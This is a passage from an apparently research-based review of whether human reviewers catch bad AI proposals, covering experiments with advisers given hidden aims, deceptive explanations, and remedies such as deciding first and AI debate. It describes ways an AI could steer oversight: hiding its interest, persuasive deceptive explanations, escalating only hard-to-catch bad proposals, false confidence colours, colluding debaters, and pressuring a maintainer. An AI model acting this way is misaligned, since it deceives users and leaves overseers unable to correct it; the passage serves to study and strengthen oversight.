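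In the preprint, 42% of people's top choices for emotional problems got worse after a conversation with the adviser that had only a hidden aim, compared with 13% after the neutral one. "Worse" here includes moving from one bad option to another. For purchases, people also improved their top choice less often with this adviser (5% of cases) than with the neutral one (32%).

Some of this reliance was reasonable, because assistants' recommendations usually have some value and nobody had told the participants that the adviser might be working against them. But participants could see the budget and the details of each option, so at least some of the bad advice conflicted with evidence in front of them. Coming to prefer a product above the stated maximum budget on the adviser's recommendation is closer to automation bias.

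### Why the tactics added so little

Adding the list of tactics did not reliably increase the effect. For emotional problems, 41.5% of choices got worse with the tactics and 42.3% without them. For purchases, both figures were around 60%.

The most likely explanation is that the simpler adviser already had most of what it needed. Both versions received a profile of the user's personality, along with instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, feelings and weaknesses before replying. Language models are also trained on a great deal of sales talk, so a list of techniques may have added little.

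The tactics may also have made people suspicious of the adviser. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% for the version with only the hidden aim and none for the neutral version. For emotional problems, suspicion was rarer and the differences could be due to chance. If tactics persuade some people and make others suspicious, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

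The study could also have missed a modest benefit from the tactics, because each of its six groups had only about 39 people. With the tactics, people's ratings moved more for purchases and less for emotional problems. Sabour and colleagues did not test any of these explanations separately.

Most participants called the adviser helpful even when it was steering them. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% found the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, as did 78.9% for the one with tactics and 97.5% for the neutral one. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem that participants didn't notice the steering, because a user may think an adviser is biased but still find its explanation of the options useful. In an approval system, a survey of reviewers' satisfaction would barely distinguish an honest adviser from one working against them.

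### Knowing that the adviser has an interest

People who trust a biased adviser by mistake should follow it less once they know about the bias. The economists Greubel, Guhling and Herweg tested this with 3,700 people in an experiment described in Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). Participants put together a savings plan and chose between two providers of the same index fund. The providers' fees differed so that, for any given plan, one provider paid out more whatever the market did.

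A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini promoted one provider, chosen by coin flip, and had instructions never to admit it. These are the shares of people who chose the better provider:

| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, interest hidden | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, interest disclosed | – | 35% |
| Human on commission, interest disclosed | – | 49% |

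Without advice, 64% of people chose correctly. The flip rate for the chatbot with the hidden interest was 53 percentage points (87 minus 34). Averaged over both directions, its users were right about 60% of the time, slightly less often than people with no adviser.

People who did not know about the instructions had good reason to follow the chatbot, because the same model identified the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. The group who knew about the conflict of interest had less reason to trust it. The researchers had introduced the chatbot to them as their bank's assistant and told them that another participant, playing the bank, would earn money according to which provider they picked. This group still followed the bad advice as often as the group who did not know.

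The human advisers also had a known interest in the choice, since they earned £2.50 for a success, but they did less damage than the bank's chatbot. Most investors sent the chatbot only one message, so it did not do more damage by saying more. A model that rated the transcripts gave the chatbot 6.2 out of 9 for persuasiveness and the humans 4.7, and this difference accounted for most of the gap in damage. Disclosure may fail here because a person who cannot work out the fees has no alternative to the adviser's argument.

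### Influence through writing and explanations

An AI can change people's opinions without recommending anything. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a study in *Science Advances* of writing software that suggests the next words. The experiments involved more than 2,500 people and covered issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Biased suggestions shifted both the essays people wrote and their own opinions in the direction of the bias. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants were unaware of the influence, and that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards stopped the shift.

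Changing one's opinion on capital punishment after seeing a few suggested words is harder to defend as reasonable learning than following a financial adviser, because the words contain little evidence. People may have persuaded themselves by writing the argument out. That would matter when the software that made a proposal also helps reviewers write their justification for approving it. But questions like this have no correct answer, so the study does not show people accepting something they could have found to be false.

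A warning helped the people who classified samples with a biased AI, but the essay writers had no visible errors to look for. Knowing that an essay assistant is biased doesn't help a writer tell which of their thoughts came from it.

Explanations give people something to examine, but they can also make a false claim more convincing. Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, had people judge news headlines with help from an AI. The AI's deceptive explanations persuaded people more than its honest ones, and did more to spread false beliefs than a wrong verdict without an explanation. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing. Reviewers who check the logic may therefore catch a deceptive explanation that is poorly argued, but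 they would need outside evidence to catch one whose logic is sound and whose facts are false.

### Which cases reach the reviewer

None of these experiments let the adviser choose which decisions to put in front of people. The researchers fixed the cases and the options, and the adviser could influence only the conversation. This leaves out half of the escalation argument. The share of bad proposals that human review stops is

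$$P(\text{stopped} \mid \text{bad}) = P(\text{escalated} \mid \text{bad}) \times \text{catch rate}.$$

Suppose a model escalates 60% of its bad proposals and reviewers catch 80% of those. Review then stops 48% of all bad proposals. If persuasive descriptions halve the catch rate, review stops only 24%. If the model doesn't change the descriptions but escalates only 10% of its bad proposals, review stops 8%, even though anyone who tested the reviewers would still find an 80% catch rate. A model could also do both, or escalate mainly the kinds of bad proposal that reviewers seldom catch.

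There is more evidence about how models describe proposals than about how they select what reviewers see. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' study, agents argued for only one side, and analysts agreed with them 86% of the time. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on a flawed reward made its incorrect programs harder to read. Neither study shows a model withholding information from a reviewer to further an aim.

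Testing that would take a different experiment, in which researchers give a model an aim that its reviewers do not share and let it decide which cases to settle itself and which to escalate. Independent experts would then judge every case, including those no reviewer saw. A comparison group of reviewers would get descriptions of the escalated cases from someone other than the model. Without the experts' judgments of the unseen cases, a reviewer who caught every bad proposal they saw would seem to be a perfect safeguard, even if the model had settled other cases badly.

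### Whether professionals resist

Shoppers and savers may be poor stand-ins for professional reviewers such as physicians, who have years of training to draw on when judging an AI's argument. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people are more likely to adopt it as their own.

Physicians did badly in the best test so far. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from a conversational AI. Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two sets of instructions. In one, the model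 was instructed to steer them towards the correct options, and in the other towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed on the correct and harmful options.

| | Steered towards correct options | Steered towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Experience did not clearly protect physicians from the adversarial AI. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with it, 141 reported nothing unusual. Only two physicians said they suspected that something was systematically steering them.

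Correct decisions fell by 58 percentage points, about twice the loss per misleading case on the leading diagnosis in Qazi and colleagues' trial. An AI that argues back may be harder to resist than a fixed recommendation containing an error, although the cases and the physicians also differed. As in that trial, part of the drop comes from not receiving good advice, but this is unlikely to explain the rise in harmful decisions unless unaided specialists would have chosen the harmful option in about half of the cases.

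After this result, it is hard to rest the case against the worry on expertise alone.

### What reviewers can check for themselves

A better objection is that none of these people could look for evidence outside the experiment. The products in Sabour and colleagues' study had no names, so nobody could search for reviews or discover that a product did not exist. The physicians could not examine the patient. A reviewer at work can call a colleague, order another test or wait a day, and has more reason to do so when a real patient may suffer. These checks could expose a false claim even if it is persuasive.

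How reassuring this is depends on the job. The loan officer can call the café's owner, but someone reviewing an AI agent's code may have no such quick way to check. A second AI arguing the other side, as some researchers propose, might help the reviewer, but none of these advisers faced one.

Reviewers sometimes catch bad proposals. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that an agent in a test pressed the human maintainer of a software project to approve a change, and the maintainer refused. This is a single case, so we can't infer from it how often such pressure would fail.

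Feedback can also protect people. Once they saw the right answers, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment soon stopped following an adviser that was always wrong. A model with a narrow aim would be harder to detect, because it could keep its reputation by giving good advice on everything unrelated to that aim.

Ordinary models, with no hidden aim in their instructions, also look less worrying. Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Science*) found that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than other people do. Yet in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), ordinary AI advice moved 1,500 participants away from their initial leanings on average, across 30 kinds of decision. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. Making the model more flattering weakened the effect, but the information in the advice usually outweighed the flattery. This suggests that a model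 designed only to please is more likely to confirm what reviewers already think than to change their minds. It is weak evidence about a model that pursues a particular outcome, since the same openness to an AI's arguments would work in that model's favour.

A model has to get past many reviewers, and a single suspicious one may be enough to start an investigation. If each reviewer has a 13% chance of suspecting a motive, as in the purchase scenarios without added tactics, the chance that at least one of 20 independent reviewers does so is about 94%. At the rate among the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study, two in 225, it is about 16%. These suspicions help only if reviewers have somewhere to report them and someone there compares the reports.

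## Tests of deciding before seeing the proposal

The most common remedy for anchoring is AI-second review, in which the loan officer would record their own estimate of a 12% risk of default before seeing the system's estimate of 72%.

Deciding before seeing the proposal should help against anchoring because the officer reads the accounts with no number in mind, so nothing steers their attention towards the late payments. If the officer later switches from "approve" to "decline", the change is also visible, and they may want to be able to justify it.

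Deciding first should help less against persuasion or misplaced trust, because the officer still makes the final decision after seeing the proposal. An officer who thinks the software is nearly always right will treat their own first answer of 12% as a mistake that the software has caught. The analysts who worked with Claude Code stated a view first and still switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The first answer can also become an anchor, and an officer who has committed to 12% may ignore good advice.

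### Early experiments

In medicine, *cognitive forcing* means interrupting a doctor's quick judgment at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise suggested replacing a different one.

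In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only on request. These are the shares of answers that named the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
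| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But they still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. The table implies that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right, which cancelled out the gain. The three forcing designs gave similar results, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

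In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of timing alone. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after recording their own.

For every finding, the AI gave a confidence figure, and a red flag appeared if the figure was 60% or more. The flag added almost no information, since the radiologists could see the figure anyway. Yet it had a large effect on how often they called a finding present:

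| AI's confidence | AI-first | AI-second |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

Crossing the AI's threshold for flagging a case raised the rate by 28 percentage points in AI-first review and 15 in AI-second review. This is better evidence of anchoring than a high rate of agreement, because the AI's evidence is nearly the same just above and just below the threshold. The radiologists may still have treated the flag as the developers' advice about where to set the threshold, which would be reasonable.

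Less anchoring did not make the radiologists more accurate. They were right on 91% of findings in AI-first review and 90% in AI-second review, while the AI alone was right on 94%. Those who decided first changed only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Since the AI was more accurate, they probably changed too few of their answers.

The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists accepted 67% of the AI's flags on these findings when they saw the AI first and 65% when they saw it second. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, and with 19 participants the pattern could easily be due to chance.

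### Less deference, similar accuracy

Later experiments were larger. In Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 623 lay people judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that was right on ten of them. In a harder task, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in 12 photographs, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Everyone answered twice, and the researchers randomly chose who saw the AI's suggestion before their first answer. That group gave their final answers after the suggestion had disappeared.

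Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average in AI-first review, a difference that chance could explain. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that got explanations written by a language model. Xu told Columbia DBMI that this deference was a form of automation bias.

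The final answers were about equally accurate whether people saw the AI's suggestion first or made their own initial decision first. The difference was half a percentage point for lay people and two points for physicians, and either difference could be due to chance. If seeing the suggestion first made people follow more of the wrong suggestions, it must also have helped them use more of the right ones.

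The measure of deference also works poorly for the physicians. Working alone, they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. A physician with that accuracy who sees two or three cases will get all of them wrong about 70% to 78% of the time, even without an AI. Many of the physicians whom the researchers classed as deferential may therefore not have known the answer. The finding that wrong suggestions barely reduced physicians' accuracy has the same problem, because their accuracy was already too low to fall much.

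Lay people who recorded an answer first were still swayed when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy fell 21.1 points below that of their first answers when a language model supplied a fluent explanation for the wrong prediction, and 14.6 points when they saw only the prediction and a confidence figure.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared general diagnosis when clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and when they saw it afterwards. Seventy American clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case and could list where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 75% before they had any help from the AI. They scored 85% when they saw its analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that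 chance could explain (95% confidence interval for the gap, −1.7 to 7.6 points).

On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored nearly 90%, and the researchers did not plant any errors, so following its advice usually improved a person's score. The result therefore does not show that seeing the AI first is safer. After clinicians in AI-second review consulted the AI, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

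The order affected the AI's answers too. In AI-second review, clinicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In the 58 cases Everett and colleagues checked, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases. The model had instructions to ignore the clinician's answers when forming its own, but they still influenced it. The AI could therefore appear to independently confirm a clinician's mistake. A hospital can avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's.

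### An AI that became less reliable

The strongest evidence against the remedy comes from a trial with planted errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The others listened and recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

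The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

The accuracy of participants' final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last as the AI became less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole trial, but in the last block the AI-first group was right 65% of the time and the AI-second group 52%. Every proposal in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the rates at which the groups caught the AI's errors.

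The trial gives better evidence that deciding first failed to help than that it did harm. The effect of the order varied across blocks by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.037). But with 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7 points. The decline in accuracy and the mismatched pictures also both occurred in that block, so the researchers can't tell which produced the gap.

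The first answers in the AI-second group rule out inability to do the task as an explanation for the failure. These answers did not get significantly worse from block to block, and from the second block on they were more accurate than participants' final answers. Participants therefore changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answers.

Participants also became less confident in their first answers, even before seeing the AI's answer for each sound. Their confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

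Given what the researchers had told them, this doubt was reasonable at first. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is right are

$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.25}{0.04 \times 0.75} = 8.$$

But that person should also expect to disagree with the AI on only about 27% of sounds. At the AI's actual accuracy, the rate would be about 30% in the first block, 45% in the second, 50% in the third and 75% in the last. Participants in the AI-second group could have noticed this rise because they had recorded their own answers, but only three people in each group mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 42% of the AI-first group and 33% of the AI-second group said it had become less reliable.

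Recording an answer first may even have made matters worse. Each disagreement with a supposedly excellent system suggested to participants that they were wrong, and they never learned the correct answer. Someone who saw the AI's answer before listening would have faced fewer such disagreements. The trial did not test this explanation directly.

### Clinicians who write first and get comments afterwards

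In another form of AI-second review, the AI proposes nothing until it has seen a person's work, and then comments on it. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes a tool of this kind at Penda Health in Nairobi, which checks clinicians' notes, starting from the clinician's own assessment.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of Penda's tool, tracked how often the tool's first check of a visit gave a red rating, which signals a serious problem. Among clinicians who could see the ratings, the share of visits that started red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. In the comparison group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers conclude that the tool trained clinicians to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared.

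This is one of the few signs that reviewers' own first judgments can improve with an AI's help. The heart-sound participants had no comparable chance to learn, because the AI's answers became less and less reliable. But the tool itself produces the ratings here, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that it rates well. This is less of a concern because the researchers found that its ratings broadly matched those of human clinicians. A fall in red ratings is also not evidence that patients recovered faster or avoided harm.

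The Penda result also shows a limit of deciding first. Clinicians who have used the tool for months write their notes before it comments on a patient, but its comments on earlier patients have already influenced what they write. If the tool tends to miss a disease, they may gradually stop looking for it.

### When deciding first pays off

Deciding first usually makes people follow the AI less. Whether that improves decisions depends on how many of the AI's proposals are bad and how much harm they do. Let $G$ be the gain in accuracy on bad proposals when reviewers decide first, and $L$ the loss on good ones. If accepting a bad proposal does $k$ times as much harm as rejecting a good one, deciding first is worthwhile when the share of bad proposals is greater than

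$$\frac{L}{L + kG}.$$

Deciding before seeing the AI's proposal can help when the AI is wrong and hurt when it is right. Fogliato and colleagues' results illustrate this, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its proposal first. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. At these rates, deciding first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. If accepting a bad proposal is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, deciding first reduces harm when more than about 5% of proposals are bad.

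This explains why studies of highly accurate AI systems find little or no improvement in overall accuracy, even when deciding first reduces deference. It does not explain the heart-sound trial, where deciding first lowered the catch rate in the last block. If $G$ is negative, deciding first is not worthwhile at any value of $k$.

The gain from deciding first depends partly on how hard the task is, because a first judgment is useful only if it is often right. Xu and colleagues' physicians named the right disease only about one time in nine, so they had few correct judgments to defend. People in the meal experiment did much better. Without AI, they found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the questions the AI got wrong.

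A good first judgment isn't enough, though, because participants in the heart-sound experiment abandoned answers that were better than their final ones. They could replay the recording, but they had no further test or colleague to settle a disagreement. They could only weigh their own impression against the AI's advertised accuracy. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistakes came from missing an ingredient, which participants could find by looking at the photograph again.

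None of these studies varied whether participants could check the answer while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The studies also differ in who took part, what they knew about the AI and how often it was wrong.

### Time and acceptance

Deciding first doesn't take much longer. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. In Everett and colleagues' trial, AI-second review took 688 seconds per case and AI-first review took 631, a difference that chance could explain. The gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, when the researchers left out six people in the AI-second group who had not followed the instructions.

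These figures come from cases that the person would have to read anyway. When an AI agent has written a thousand lines of code, judging independently before seeing it could mean writing the code again. A reviewer could instead record in advance which method to use and what result to expect, but none of these trials tested that.

Reviewers may also resist having to decide first. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists found the AI useful for 36% of images when they saw its output first, but for only 17% when they saw it second. When they saw it second, they also felt that the AI slowed them down more, although the recorded times did not differ. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Reviewers who find the first judgment pointless can enter a careless answer just to reveal the proposal, which would give little protection against anchoring.

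Recording reviewers' first judgments can help a hospital or bank notice that an AI is failing, even if it doesn't improve the reviewers' decisions. In the heart-sound trial, few participants noticed that the AI was failing, but anyone comparing the participants' first answers with the AI's would have seen disagreement increase from block to block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such malfunctions. Rising disagreement doesn't show whether the AI or the reviewers have got worse, so someone would still have to check a sample of cases against the right answers.

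## Tests of other review designs

Some designs have reviewers make their own decision before they see the AI's proposal. Others change what reviewers see with the proposal, or how the organisation checks its reviewers. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts most remedies for overreliance into two groups. One gets people to weigh the evidence for themselves, as deciding first does. The other helps people judge how reliable the AI is, usually by showing them an explanation or a confidence level. That information often comes from the AI itself, so it could help reviewers catch honest mistakes but fail when the model is pursuing a goal of its own.

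### Confidence signals

Qazi and colleagues, who planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations to physicians in Pakistan, tested confidence signals in another trial in 2026. They gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with or without a statement of the model's accuracy and a colour code for its confidence. The accuracy figure can correct a physician who generally trusts the model too much or too little. The colour code can help physicians choose which recommendations to check, but only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

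Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposals are bad, and reviewers catch 40 of them when the AI gives no signal of its confidence. The AI then starts marking the proposals it is less certain about red and the rest green, and 60 of the bad ones are red. Reviewers look harder at the red proposals and relax on the green ones, so they catch 80% of the bad red ones and 20% of the bad green ones, for a total of 56 instead of 40. But a model with a hidden aim could mark all 100 bad proposals green. Reviewers would then catch 20, half as many as with no signal.

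The numbers are invented, but the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study did put in less effort when the AI was confident. A stated accuracy figure can also mislead without any hidden aim, as the outdated 96% did in the heart-sound trial.

If reviewers can't trust the model, the signal has to come from another source. A hospital could count how often the model's past recommendations of the same type were wrong, although it would have no record for new types of case. A second AI could score each proposal, as Anthropic's automated check does for agents' commands, but the second AI might miss the first model's errors, particularly if both were trained on similar data. Either source should still be safer than a colour chosen by the model under review.

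### Explanations

The best result for explanations comes from a mammogram study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. They worked alone the first time, with an AI's ratings the second time, and with both ratings and heatmaps the third time. The heatmaps coloured the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category.

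The researchers counted how often radiologists followed a shifted rating in AI-first review, and how often they switched from a correct first reading to the shifted rating in AI-second review.

| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| AI-second | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Heatmaps appear to halve both kinds of error, but all the radiologists saw them last. By then they were reading the same images for the third time and had more practice with this AI, which could explain part of the drop. The researchers' adjusted estimates are also smaller, with the odds of an error falling by 44% for AI-first review and 39% for AI-second review, whereas the raw counts in the table imply about 60% for each.

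Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps, by contrast, recovered little of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using a biased AI. One likely reason is that the two studies introduced errors differently. Pesapane's team changed the ratings after the AI had produced them, and the heatmaps probably still came from the unaltered model. If so, they showed the basis for a different rating from the one on the screen, and a specialist could notice the mismatch. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had to work out from the highlighted areas alone that the model was relying on the wrong features. They also treated patients with respiratory failure rather than specializing in reading one kind of image.

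Written explanations have done worse than heatmaps. When the AI in Xu and colleagues' study was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell more with a fluent explanation than with only a prediction and a confidence figure. Unlike a heatmap, which shows the reader where to look, a written explanation can give reasons that sound good even when the image doesn't support them.

An explanation should therefore help reviewers catch honest errors when it points to something they can check. If the model has its own aim, a written explanation gives it another chance to persuade the reviewer, and Danry and colleagues found deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones. A heatmap is somewhat safer because software calculates it from the model's workings instead of the model writing it. But it shows only which parts of the input the model used.

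### Evidence without a recommendation

Another design drops the recommendation and uses the AI only to help people explore the evidence. Benk and Miller tested this with 290 members of the British public. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

The researchers measured the criterion, or how much evidence people needed before saying the theme was present. A lower criterion means people said yes more readily. People without AI had a criterion of 1.16.

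| What participants saw | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, no recommendation | −0.09 |

All but the last of these changes were statistically significant. The largest drop was among people who saw explanations and uncertainty cues, which designers add to make people more careful. People who saw a recommendation, with or without the explanation, also lowered their threshold further between the training and test rounds. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the ability to tell real themes from false ones.

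Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but whether it did harm depends on the task. If themes were present about half the time and both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the best criterion would be 0, and the recommendations moved people towards it. But Benk and Miller have forensic investigations in mind, where saying yes means naming a suspect. A lower threshold there could lead to more false accusations even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

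They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their experts were lay people who knew more about this kind of puzzle. These participants distinguished themes better than the novices did, but their thresholds were no different. This result is weak evidence by itself about professionals.

Participants who worked without a recommendation spent an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. If these results carried over to a bank, it would pay for two-thirds more of its officers' time without reducing the number of mistakes, though the mix of mistakes would change.

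Without a recommendation, the most obvious means of steering the reviewer is gone, but whoever selects the evidence can still steer. Lending software could lead the reviewer to reject the café's loan application just by leaving out its catering contract. The design protects against a model with its own aim only if the reviewer can get the evidence without going through the model.

### One adviser or two

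An opponent can point out what an adviser omits. In *AI debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an early experiment by Michael and colleagues, many of the judges' errors in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

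*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging result. People answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. The advisers could quote from the story, and a separate tool marked each quotation that matched the text.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans and others online to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments and selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

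| Judges' accuracy | No advice, or before it | One adviser | Two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (one), 63% (two) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (one), 41% (two) | 49% | 58% |

Two advisers beat one every time, but the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. All of these questions had two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. Carro and colleagues' debate judges started at 41%, so they would have improved to about 50% if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The single-adviser group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. With roughly 90 judges, a final accuracy of 58% is also within the range that guessing could produce.

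In Rahman and colleagues' study, a single adviser made people less accurate when it argued for a falsehood. They ended up right in only 37% of those sessions, although 61% had been right before the conversation. They ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, and in 70% of sessions with debate.

If reviewers of real proposals behaved the same way, adding an opponent would raise the catch rate from 37% to 70% and lower accuracy on good proposals from 84% to 70%. Debate would then improve overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of proposals were bad, by the formula used for deciding first. If accepting a bad proposal did ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the threshold would be 4%. People might well trust a single adviser more if it were usually right, which would change both thresholds.

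In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with a model that was right on 75% of the questions. They told 192 participants that it was correct most of the time but not always. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading these arguments made no difference to overall accuracy but helped on the questions the model got wrong, as we would expect from the calculation.

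In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This weakens the case that reviewers will catch errors once they can look for outside evidence. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results. They found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

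### When debate favours the truth

Debate works as a safeguard only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, as it was in Khan and colleagues' experiment. When they used language models as judges, choosing more persuasive arguments for both sides made the judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they had the right answer. Making a single adviser more persuasive made the judges less accurate.

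Jones and colleagues found no such advantage for the truth when people were unsure. In one-on-one conversations, their AI advisers were less persuasive for false claims than for true ones only when the listener was already confident of the truth. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

The verified quotations may explain much of the difference. Khan and colleagues' judges did not have to trust either adviser about what the story contained, because a tool outside both models had checked the quotations. Most of Jones and colleagues' conversations had no such check on the evidence and no opposing adviser. A company that wants debate to protect its reviewers should probably put as much work into the checking tool as into the second adviser.

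Another risk is that the two advisers share a hidden aim. Carro and colleagues used two instances of the same model. If that model had a hidden aim, both instances might have it, and the one arguing against a proposal they favoured could deliberately argue badly. None of these experiments tested that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work comparing four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

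Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI has had mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain that drop.

### Several reviewers

After people had judged a debate alone, Carro and colleagues combined their answers to see how groups would have voted. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3%. In the abstract, they compare these results with the groups' votes before the debate, which were right less than half of the time. But individual judges were already right about 61% of the time after the debate, so voting added only one to four points. Letting people discuss the question did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

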